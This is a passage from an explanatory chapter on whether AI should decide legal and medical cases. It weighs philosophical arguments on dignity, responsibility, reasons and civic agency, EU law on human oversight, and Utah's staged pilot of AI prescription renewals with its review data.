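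## Decisions that may belong to people even when a machine is as accurate

Suppose a program decides cases as accurately as the people it would replace, its mistakes are no worse than theirs, and nobody disputes the test results. The only question left is whether the program should have the authority to decide.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that there are tasks people ought not to give computers, even if computers can do them. Weizenbaum was the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, and it alarmed him that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated treatment. He granted that a computer could make legal and psychiatric decisions, and that some of them might even be correct. He still thought people should not give it such tasks, because it would reach its decisions on grounds that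 no human being should accept.

Weizenbaum also wrote that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make computers wise. This position is weaker because it would no longer apply if someone found out how. There are four more recent arguments that delegating a decision can be wrong even if the program decides as well as a person. They concern the dignity of the person judged, the need for someone to answer for the decision, the reasons behind it, and what citizens lose by handing it over.

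### Dignity

The philosopher Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, considers decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as a judge does to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, the respect due to people simply because they are moral agents.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, recognition respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. That person must understand what the decision means for this particular life, adopt it as their own, and communicate it.
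3. A program can't do this, because it doesn't share human vulnerability and can't take responsibility for what it does.
4. Letting a program sentence a defendant therefore fails to respect him, even if a judge would have passed the same sentence.

Susienka objects that a judge who leaves the decision to a program neglects her duty to the defendant. This is different from the objection that nobody could be blamed for a mistake. A doctor who reads out a program's conclusion without adopting it as his own judgement neglects his duty in the same way. Sending every defendant to the same program would treat them equally, but on this view the judge would still neglect her duty to each of them.

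Susienka adds that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a report about people like them, since probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". That claim is too strong, because a patient who hears from his surgeon that an operation succeeds nine times in ten learns something about his own prospects. Volokh points out that human judges generalise too, as when they discount the evidence of a litigant's close friend because friends tend to be biased.

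Volokh replies to arguments of this kind mainly by distinguishing compassionate judges from compassionate judgments. Perhaps no machine can be wise or merciful, but the panel in his blind test could rate opinions for compassion as well as legal soundness. If the program won, insisting on a human judge would give defendants less compassionate rulings. He also quotes a song by Yuliy Kim about lawyers who defended Soviet critics of the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. The judges in the song have grey hair, wrinkles and families, just like other people, but they don't show those in front of them the understanding that people hope for from a human judge.

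Volokh treats a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results. For Susienka, part of their value lies in the relationship between the judge and the person judged. Volokh is persuasive about mercy, because a prisoner benefits from serving two years instead of five whether a person or a machine chose the shorter sentence. He is less persuasive about recognition. A well-written letter of condolence from a hospital can mean nothing to a family once they learn that nobody there had thought about the patient. Some legal and medical decisions also matter partly because someone has thought about the person affected, though few defendants would accept three more years in prison for that recognition.

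Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those about liberty, health and relationships, and wants public debate to settle which. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, and that someone who has suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge. She wouldn't stop them from having one, so the right belongs to the person judged, who can give it up.

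Adding a person with the power to overrule the program may not satisfy her. She expects such people to accept the output most of the time, and cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

### The testimony gap

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm but can't be blamed, and no person had enough control over it to be fairly blamed either. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that the same gap arises earlier, when someone believes the machine's output.

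They start from the widely shared view that machines can't be morally responsible. They hold it because they think a responsible being must be capable of remorse, and nobody could tell whether something like a filing cabinet felt any. The rest of their argument works with any reason for the same view.

Their other premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing yourself to defend it and to act as if it were true. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't grasped what he is claiming. If asserting something means taking responsibility for it, and machines can't take responsibility, then machines can't assert anything. The words "no tumour" on a screen are then not testimony, and they justify a doctor in acting only if some person takes responsibility for them.

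Brandom compares a human observer with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener who has noticed that the parrot is always right can conclude that something red is nearby. But she is using the parrot as a measuring instrument, and if it misleads her, the mistake is hers. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks. People rarely notice this, because a manufacturer, regulator or employer has usually vouched for the machine before they use it.

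One reply is that institutions can take responsibility for machines, as they do for lifts and blood tests, and Sparrow and Flenady largely agree. A qualified person in a suitable position can vouch for a system, and other people can judge whether that person is entitled to. The person does not always have to be able to explain how the system works, since having observed its reliability over time may be enough. This fits computational reliabilism but adds that someone must be answerable for the evidence. The community can later withdraw its acceptance, so Sparrow and Flenady describe the gap as "plastered over" and never closed.

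The argument therefore allows delegation but rules out some ways of arranging it. Suppose a radiologist has to sign 300 AI-written all-clears in an eight-hour day. She has 96 seconds for each, so she can't vouch for any of them. The medical director who commissioned the trial of the AI program, and who sees its monthly error figures, can vouch for the program as a whole. Holding the radiologist responsible would be unjust, and the hospital would do better to name the director as the person responsible.

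Someone has to be named as responsible for the decision. If responsibility requires the capacity for remorse, a program can't bear it, and a company or a ministry can bear it only through particular people who work there.

Sparrow and Flenady also argue that keeping a person at the last step makes little difference in war. An AI that only supplies a list of targets is no less troubling if soldiers then routinely attack the targets on it. If the press accounts of the Minab strike are right, people approved the target, but nobody could properly vouch for the old record that classified the school as a military site.

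### Predicting a verdict and reaching one

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, the legal philosopher Ebrahimi Afrouzi also criticizes Volokh's proposal for AI judges. He grants that the program is perfectly accurate and asks what its rulings would be based on.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines two creatures who can predict, word for word, what a good human judge would write. A Martian does it by tracking every particle in the universe, and a "syntax monster" does it from patterns in existing texts. Each takes over as judge and rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian's honest answer is about particles and the monster's is about word patterns. Neither answer justifies the payment. If a human judge's only explanation were that she had missed lunch, Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could do the same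 here.

He then applies the example to AI:

1. In any legal system worth having, judges decide on the basis of reasons that at least aim to justify the ruling.
2. AI systems base their outputs on correlations, which don't aim to justify anything.
3. An AI ruling therefore lacks the required basis, even if its text is identical to a good judge's.

The argument doesn't apply to every job. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because she also relies on correlations. It doesn't apply to breathalysers either, because the law sets the limit and requires drivers to stay within it, while the device only supplies a fact.

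Volokh anticipated the complaint that an AI judge's opinion would be insincere. He requires only that a program give reasons that support its result, and he doubts that human judges can reliably offer more. People rightly condemn insincerity when a judge rules to please voters or win promotion, but a program has no career to advance.

Volokh relies on persuasion in cases where the law allows several defensible results. Ebrahimi Afrouzi has a serious reply, which is that someone could attach good reasons to a verdict reached by studying the planets. A ruling binds people partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons. That process matters most when several results are defensible, because it is then a large part of what makes one of them the right one.

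The second premise is weaker. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that all AI of the present kind, however advanced, only predicts what people would do or would regard as correct. But developers now also train models by rewarding answers that an automatic checker confirms, which is different from training them to match people. A process can also be statistical at one level and follow reasons at another. He replies that conscious reasoning can't be reduced to events in the brain, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to events in a circuit. Philosophers dispute both claims.

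A court could at least test whether a program responds to legal reasons. It could change one legally relevant fact in a case, then one irrelevant fact, and see whether each change alters the ruling. If only the relevant changes altered rulings across thousands of cases, it would be harder to argue that reasons play no part. This wouldn't convince Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who already grants that the program's rulings would match a good judge's.

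He worries more about juries, because jurors give no reasons for a verdict and may each have different ones. He suggests that juries decide facts, for which correlations may be good enough, or that each juror has reasons even if they stay secret. He isn't sure either answer works, and says he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury. The first answer would also allow for AI jurors.

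Ebrahimi Afrouzi doesn't think a right of appeal would solve the problem, because everyone who lost would have grounds to appeal a ruling that lacked a proper basis, and a judge who reconsidered each case from scratch would make the program redundant. But not everyone with grounds to appeal would do so. Suppose a program decides 10,000 parking disputes and 800 of the losers ask for a judge. The judges then hear only 800 cases, and the other losers have accepted a ruling they could have refused. This works only if appeals are free and easy, since otherwise people may stay silent because they can't afford to object. The judges also have to look at each case afresh, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi fears that overworked judges would simply approve what the program wrote.

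### Identical rulings by different authors

The public seems to share some of his unease. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by AI could have the authority of human law even if the reasoning were perfect. He discusses the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's view that due process means being heard by a person who must respond in good faith. For example, a woman who contests a fine in small-claims court expects someone to listen to her explanation and tell her how it affected the result.

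In an earlier experiment, Avery showed people the same court ruling about the use of a public park. Avery told some participants that the court had worked alone, others that AI had done the research, and others that AI had done both the research and the drafting and the court had only approved the result. Participants gave the AI-drafted ruling significantly less moral authority than the court's own. Using AI only for research also reduced the ruling's moral authority, but by less. A parallel experiment with legislation had similar results.

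Avery says the evidence comes from a few surveys with modest samples. The surveys also can't show that people are right to react this way. Volokh accepts that public refusal to recognise AI judges might be reason enough not to have them, even if the refusal were irrational, but he expects attitudes to change. A 1969 Harris poll found that 26% of Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation, and by 1978 a poll found that 60% did. An objection based on public opinion may therefore not last.

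### Civic agency

Susienka also argues that handing over hard decisions to programs harms the people who do it. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy needs every adult to help form the values by which people live together. He thought it breaks down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for what their society does. In Susienka's view, people keep the capacity for moral judgement by exercising it and feeling its weight, so if programs take over the hard decisions, people will lose both that capacity and the belief that they have anything to contribute, however good the programs' decisions are.

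A judge who applies a law to a real person may also come to doubt the law. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Her examples of refusal include people who defied the US Fugitive Slave Act and juries that would not convict. A program built to match the average judge of the 1850s would have consistently sent escaped slaves back. Many human judges did the same, but they could have refused.

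This example shows a weakness in the assumption that a machine is as accurate as a person. Testers can measure accuracy only against the standards people hold at the time, and some of those standards may be wrong. If people stop applying the standards themselves, they may take longer to notice the errors in them.

The argument is harder to apply to a single case. No single delegated decision destroys anyone's capacity for judgement, so the argument doesn't justify making a particular claimant wait for a judge. Most citizens never sentence anybody, and they can still exercise judgement by serving on juries, voting and arguing about the rules that a program applies. The argument also depends on a prediction that people will lose this capacity. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors can lose a skill they stop using, but moral judgement may not work the same way. The prediction has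 some support from a 2025 experiment, cited by Avery, in which people deferred to AI in moral decisions and felt less responsible for them.

If the prediction is right, the remedy is to leave enough decisions with people. A court could send one case in five, chosen at random, to a judge, which would keep judges in practice and let the court keep comparing their decisions with the program's.

### The cost of waiting for a person

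Reserving decisions for people has a downside for those who now get a slow decision, a biased one or none. Volokh thinks the public already resents the courts for being slow and too expensive for people who can't afford a good lawyer. Cheaper and faster rulings would help those people most.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that backlogs come from underfunding, which is a political choice, and that a backlog and an AI judge are not the only options. This is a good answer to a government that underfunds its courts and then buys an AI judge, but it doesn't help someone whose appeal is waiting this year and who can't appoint more judges.

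Suppose a benefits tribunal receives 12,000 appeals a year and its judges can hear 9,000. After four years, 12,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant will wait 16 months. If the tribunal let everyone choose between a decision by the program now and a hearing before a judge later, and a quarter chose the program, the queue would stop growing and those who cared most about a human hearing could still have one.

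But someone who can't pay next month's rent isn't free to wait 16 months, so her consent to the program means little. Susienka also warns that using AI to relieve delays weakens the incentive to hire and train people, which would make the wait for a judge even longer. A government could address both problems by guaranteeing anyone who asks a hearing before a judge within, say, three months. It would have to pay for enough judges to keep that promise.

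Organisations can also agree to AI arbitration on behalf of people who have little bargaining power. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on test disputes and a range of acceptable results before either approved an AI arbitrator. That would protect customers better than a contract clause they never read.

### What each argument rules out

| Argument | Does it bar all delegation? | What would satisfy it |
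|---|---|---|
| Dignity | No, though it supports a right to a human decision in some grave cases | A person who adopts the decision and communicates it, unless the person judged prefers the program |
| Testimony gap | No | Named, qualified people who answer for the system |
| Judicial reasons | Yes, for rulings on what the law demands, and perhaps not for findings of fact | A judge who decides the case afresh |
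| Civic agency | No | Enough decisions left to people to keep their judgement in use |

Only Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument supports a ban, and it depends on a disputed claim about what AI can ever be. The other three support conditions that an institution could meet. The best-supported condition is that a person be responsible for the decision, because even people who reject the philosophy behind the testimony gap want someone to answer for a wrong decision. A right to a human decision on request is also well supported, since it protects people who value recognition without forcing a human decision on those who would rather have a quick answer.

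These protections depend on the situation of the person judged. A benefits claimant can choose, object and appeal, but someone an army has identified as a target can do none of these, and nobody can reverse the decision afterwards. Susienka leaves weapons aside because her argument relies on the duties of particular roles, such as a doctor's duty to a patient. But if delegation is acceptable in a tribunal because people can consent and appeal, the case for delegating the choice of a human target is much weaker, even if the machine is as accurate as a person.

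### Trustworthy institutions

The institutional account of trustworthy AI combines several of these conditions. Purves and colleagues developed it for systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm, such as a loan or a prison sentence. It assesses the program together with its institution, and requires competence, responsiveness to the morally relevant facts, and public evidence of both. Purves and colleagues reject the view that only full moral agents can be trustworthy, which would make "trustworthy AI" a contradiction. They also reject the view that trustworthy means only reliable, because an AI system would then be trustworthy only in the sense that a hammer is.

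Suppose a benefits office uses a program that applies the rules almost perfectly, including a rule that late claims are rejected. A woman misses the deadline because she was in a coma, and the program rejects her claim. If an official reads her explanation and can waive the deadline, the office has responded to the fact that she was in a coma, although the program didn't. If no official can do this, the office is competent but unresponsive. If officials waive deadlines but the office publishes nothing about how often or why, claimants have no good grounds for trusting the office.

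Official lists of criteria for trustworthy AI usually include fairness, accountability and transparency. Purves and colleagues complain that the lists don't explain why a system that meets them deserves trust. The institutional account can explain why. Transparency, for example, matters because it provides public evidence, so releasing a million lines of code that no outsider can interpret would achieve little.

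The account fits with Sparrow and Flenady's demand for people who can vouch for a machine, but it doesn't require a human decision in every case. If the program treated a coma as an excuse for a late claim, and published audits showed that it handled such cases well, the office could meet all three conditions without an official reading the file. Susienka would still say that the claimant had lost something.

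### Where the law draws the line

European law gives people a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

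An organisation could use the word "solely" to escape the rule by having a clerk approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The EU AI Act regulates the design and use of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

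As of December 2026, these oversight duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as law enforcement and credit assessment. An amending regulation came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date also covers AI used in the administration of justice. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

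The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it imposes no duty of oversight on an army that uses such a system to choose targets.

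The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and revised in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It allows them to use AI for tasks such as summarising documents, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis.

A few months before the first version, Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal said publicly that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. Avery reports that Birss called the result "jolly useful" and said he already knew what the answer should be. He could therefore vouch for the paragraph, whereas a judge new to that area would have had to read the cases before doing so.

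## Handing over a decision in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

An institution that isn't sure whether to let a program decide can start with a person reviewing every decision, then reduce the review as evidence builds up. Volokh's route from AI interpreter to AI judge works this way. Two proposals from 2026 offer criteria for when each step is justified. The US state of Utah has been running a staged handover of prescription renewals with real patients since January 2026.

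### Two schemes for graded delegation

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a method for teams that share their work with AI. Before delegating a task, the team rates four things:

- Structure: how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are.
- Verifiability: how feasible it is to check the output.
- Consequence of error: anything from an internal slip that someone can correct to legal, financial or physical harm.
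- Demonstrated capability: how well the AI has done on this type of task so far, from unproven through emerging and established to mature.

The ratings place the task in one of four tiers. In tier 1, the AI helps a person do the work. In tier 2, the AI does the work and a person reviews all of it before anyone uses it. In tier 3, people check a sample afterwards. In tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and carry out occasional audits. In every tier, a named person is accountable for the output. These are some of the rows in Bara's matrix:

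| Task and AI | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well structured, easy to verify, mature AI | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well structured, verifiable with effort, established AI | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Partly structured, verifiable with effort, emerging AI | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly structured or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
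| Unproven AI | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

When an error could do serious harm, a person has to review every output before it is used, however good the AI's record is. In the last column, an unproven AI also has no tier to start from on a high-consequence task. Because an AI can move up only on evidence from lower tiers, the evidence would have to come from somewhere else, such as a trial on old cases.

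An AI needs at least five work cycles in tier 2 without a critical error to move to tier 3, but one critical error sends it back immediately, and any team member can trigger the demotion. This asymmetry makes sense because the pressure to save time mostly pushes teams to delegate more. But the threshold counts cycles, not cases, so a team that reviews ten outputs per cycle could switch to sampling after 50 clean ones, which by the 3/*n* rule leaves a possible error rate of up to 6%. Bara describes the thresholds as informed estimates and has not tested the scheme in practice.

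Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a looser standard that they call justified delegation. They would give a system authority over the largest class of tasks for which it can meet four conditions: it is competent, it stays within the limits of its authority, people can see its results and side effects, and it can return to a safe state when something goes wrong. They offer this as a heuristic rather than a score. On their view, a narrow system whose results are easy to verify may deserve more authority than a more capable one whose results are harder to verify. They also point out that asking a person about an irreversible action after the system has taken it only notifies them and gives them no control.

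The reliance formula includes the downsides of leaving the task with people, but neither scheme does. Those downsides are the main argument for the Utah pilot.

### What Utah allowed

Doctronic is a company that offers an AI that answers health questions and sells video visits with doctors. It proposed letting the AI renew routine prescriptions, which Utah law reserves for licensed clinicians. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such rules for a trial, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, only with the consent of the agency that regulates the field. Here that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

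The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how Doctronic's system can renew prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The system compares the label with data from Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, the system sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

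About 190 drugs are on the list, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Controlled substances and injectable drugs are not. The system must pass a request to a physician if the case is complex or the information conflicts, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. The agreement sets out three stages of review:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
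|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) and Medical Economics (2026) described the first stage as 250 reviews for each class of medication, which would be much more evidence than the agreement requires.

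The largest change comes between stages one and two, when the program goes from advising physicians, who must approve every renewal, to deciding alone. A physician who disagrees with a stage-two renewal may find out only after the patient has started taking the pills. Pharmacists are a partial safeguard, since they see that a renewal came from an AI and can question it.

By stage three, most renewals get no physician review. Suppose the program handles 2,000 renewals a month and four of them are dangerous. A 5% sample would miss all four about 81% of the time, and a 10% sample about 66% of the time.

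The agreement lists what the company must measure in stage one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the AI has to reach. Bara's scheme would require one. It would also vary the level of review by drug. Blood thinner renewals would always be fully reviewed, because a wrong one can cause a fatal bleed, while vitamin D renewals could eventually be issued without review.

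### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, learned of the agreement only after the service had launched. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without one, they wrote, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

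The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and a physician was still approving every renewal. The AI would have to be consistently safe in stage one before stage two could begin. The state also reminded the board that its role was advisory, but invited it to review the data and comment on future proposals. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

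The state's reply is a good defence of stage one but a weak defence of the later stages, which lack the physician's approval that makes stage one safe. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension partly because the staged plan would make human oversight intermittent.

The board's argument also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with a careful physician who reconsiders every refill. In some clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of each. If the AI would replace that limited review, it should be compared with that instead. Neither letter gives an error rate for ordinary renewals, so readers can't tell from them how low the AI's error rate would have to be.

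### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that the AI could renew a drug without seeing the patient's health record. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but a clinic's record may also show that her kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that a doctor told her last month to stop taking the drug.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared three options:

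- Option A: the AI may renew a drug only if it can retrieve the patient's record, or if she agrees to a free video visit with one of Doctronic's clinicians.
- Option B: Doctronic must recommend the record or the visit, and must ask patients who decline both for their reasons.
- Option C: nothing changes.

The office recommended option B, arguing that people already renew prescriptions on limited information. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so option A might shut out the people the pilot could help most. The memo also cites an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, though easier renewals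 could prevent only some of those deaths.

The office conceded that these comparisons are imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Records also matter most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

The main reason for preferring B to A is harder to accept. The memo claims that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin and statins, and the memo gives kidney tests for patients on metformin and liver tests for patients on statins as examples of useful laboratory results.

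The same memo proposes stricter rules for several drugs still on the list. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the related drug clopidogrel, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any warning sign would send the request to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit at about 90 days. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

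These rules are better than a single policy for 190 drugs because they require more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. They also weaken the argument that the list had already dealt with the problem. By November the state had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

### What the agreement figures count

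Doctronic said in its proposal to the state that its AI's treatment plans had aligned with clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describe these results, and the figures measure different things.

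| Figure | What it counts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | Urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's | A study by Doctronic's founders and colleagues |
| 72% | Renewal requests that the AI recommended approving | The AI |
| 91% | Recommended renewals that the first physician found appropriate | Doctronic's physicians |
| 97% | Recommended renewals that either the first or a second physician found appropriate | Doctronic's physicians |
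| 69% | Requests the AI passed to a physician who agreed that it should have | Doctronic's physicians |

The 99.2% comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, none of which tested the renewal service. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of visits, so the diagnoses differed in 95. The treatment plans failed to align in only four visits, so at least 91 patients had different diagnoses but plans that still counted as aligned. That can be reasonable, since many minor infections call for the same rest and fluids. But the 99.2% is very weak evidence of whether the AI would notice that a patient should stop taking a drug.

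At the pilot's rates, the AI would recommend renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of those recommendations and want more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. The AI would pass the remaining 280 requests to a physician, who would consider about 87 of those referrals overcautious. Across both kinds of decision, the AI and the first physician agreed about 85% of the time.

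Most of the disagreements are not known to be errors. For example, a physician may ask for a blood test that turns out to be normal. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated the disagreements in its early reports as a minor-to-moderate risk at most, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months.

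The 97% agreement rate is the least useful of the pilot's figures, because the review procedure could raise it but not lower it. A second physician checked the renewals that the first had questioned and accepted about two-thirds of them, but no one rechecked the renewals that the first had accepted.

Even the 91% may overstate quality. The reviewers work for the company, and they saw the AI's recommendation, which exposed them to automation bias. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which might have left out something like a recent hospital stay. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the board in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to use independently.

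In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot for having no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing its findings. The state has since published results and begun an independent review. But in August, Fierce Healthcare was still reporting the May figures, and the pilot was still in stage one.

Doctronic may also change the AI. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more requests now that physicians had called some referrals overcautious. The other founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add injectable drugs later. The state has said it isn't rushing to make the AI less cautious. If the company does tune it, physicians should review every renewal again for a while, because the old agreement rate would have been measured on a more cautious version.

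### What 250 patients can show

Suppose physicians reviewed all 250 patients in stage one and found no serious error. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%, or one patient in 83. If the program then renewed prescriptions for 10,000 patients a year, as many as 120 could receive a seriously wrong renewal. If stage two also found no serious error, the limit would fall to 0.24%, but by then the AI would already have been deciding alone for 1,000 patients.

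Those limits are averages over the whole list of drugs. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, many drugs would have one patient or none, so even if physicians found no errors, we would learn almost nothing about blood thinners in particular. If physicians reviewed 250 patients in each class of medication, as the press reported, the 1.2% limit would apply to each class separately. That would be an improvement, though a class can still contain both a mild drug and a dangerous one.

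Testers could look for rare errors without waiting for more patients. They could invent patients with a hidden problem, such as taking a blood thinner with an operation due next week, and see whether the AI asks the question that reveals it. An outside team has already tried to make the system misbehave and found possible weaknesses, though the state concluded that safeguards substantially limit the danger to ordinary users. Invented patients who answer honestly would instead test whether the AI protects people who don't know what to mention.

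### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems with it, but that courts haven't yet decided whether a company behind an AI has the same responsibility.

The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but the state found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The May memo proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. This matters more than the insurance, because a liability policy is of little use to a patient if the company can show that it isn't liable.

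Each renewal may still carry a doctor's name. Under the agreement, the state won't take licensing action against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair, because the doctor didn't make the decision, but it also means that the name on the bottle doesn't identify anyone who vouched for the renewal. Sparrow and Flenady's argument rules out this arrangement. Utah could require the company to name someone who vouches for the program.

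### The acne pilot and other newcomers

On 5 October 2026, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health start issuing new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and those for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. These early stages are shorter than Doctronic's. That is easier to defend for drugs whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but Nolla's AI also has to choose the treatment.

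The state has also changed how it sets up pilots. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. In the same month, the state approved a second renewal service, from August AI, which needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. This requirement gives regulators a chance to judge whether the evidence is good enough, which a patient count alone does not. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI's service also screens patients for suicidal thoughts.

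### The pilot compared with two other tests

Suppose Doctronic's AI had also taken a Turing test and a version of Volokh's blind test that compared its renewal decisions with those of practising physicians.

| Criterion | Turing test | Blind comparison with physicians | Evidence from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task boundary | Shows whether the AI can chat like a person on any subject, with no link to renewals | Covers the drugs and patients in the test | Clear limits on drugs and doses; outside testers found some weaknesses under attack |
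| Reliability | Shows how often judges take it for a person | Shows whether its decisions are at least as good as those of the average physician | Company physicians accepted 91% of recommended renewals, but not blind |
| Stakes | An odd phrase can cost more than a missed drug interaction | Shows how serious the errors are, if the panel weights them and sees enough cases | No serious incident reported in about three months; too few patients to rule out rare harm |
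| Checkability | None | Shows whether experts with the full file can judge a decision | Physicians asked for more information in 9% of recommended renewals; full health records were not required |
| Process | Hidden by design | Hidden, unless testers change one fact at a time and watch the decision | The company must log each decision point, but a log may not explain the model's choice |
| Authority to decide | None | None | The state has waived its licensing rules for a limited time; liability is unsettled |

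The blind comparison would be a better test of reliability than the pilot, and Utah could still run one. The AI and several outside physicians could each decide the same 1,000 past requests, using full health records, and a panel could rate the decisions without knowing who made them. This would also give an error rate for ordinary renewals, which is currently missing. The pilot's advantage is that it tests the AI with real patients, who forget what they take and misread questions.

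### What more outcome data could settle

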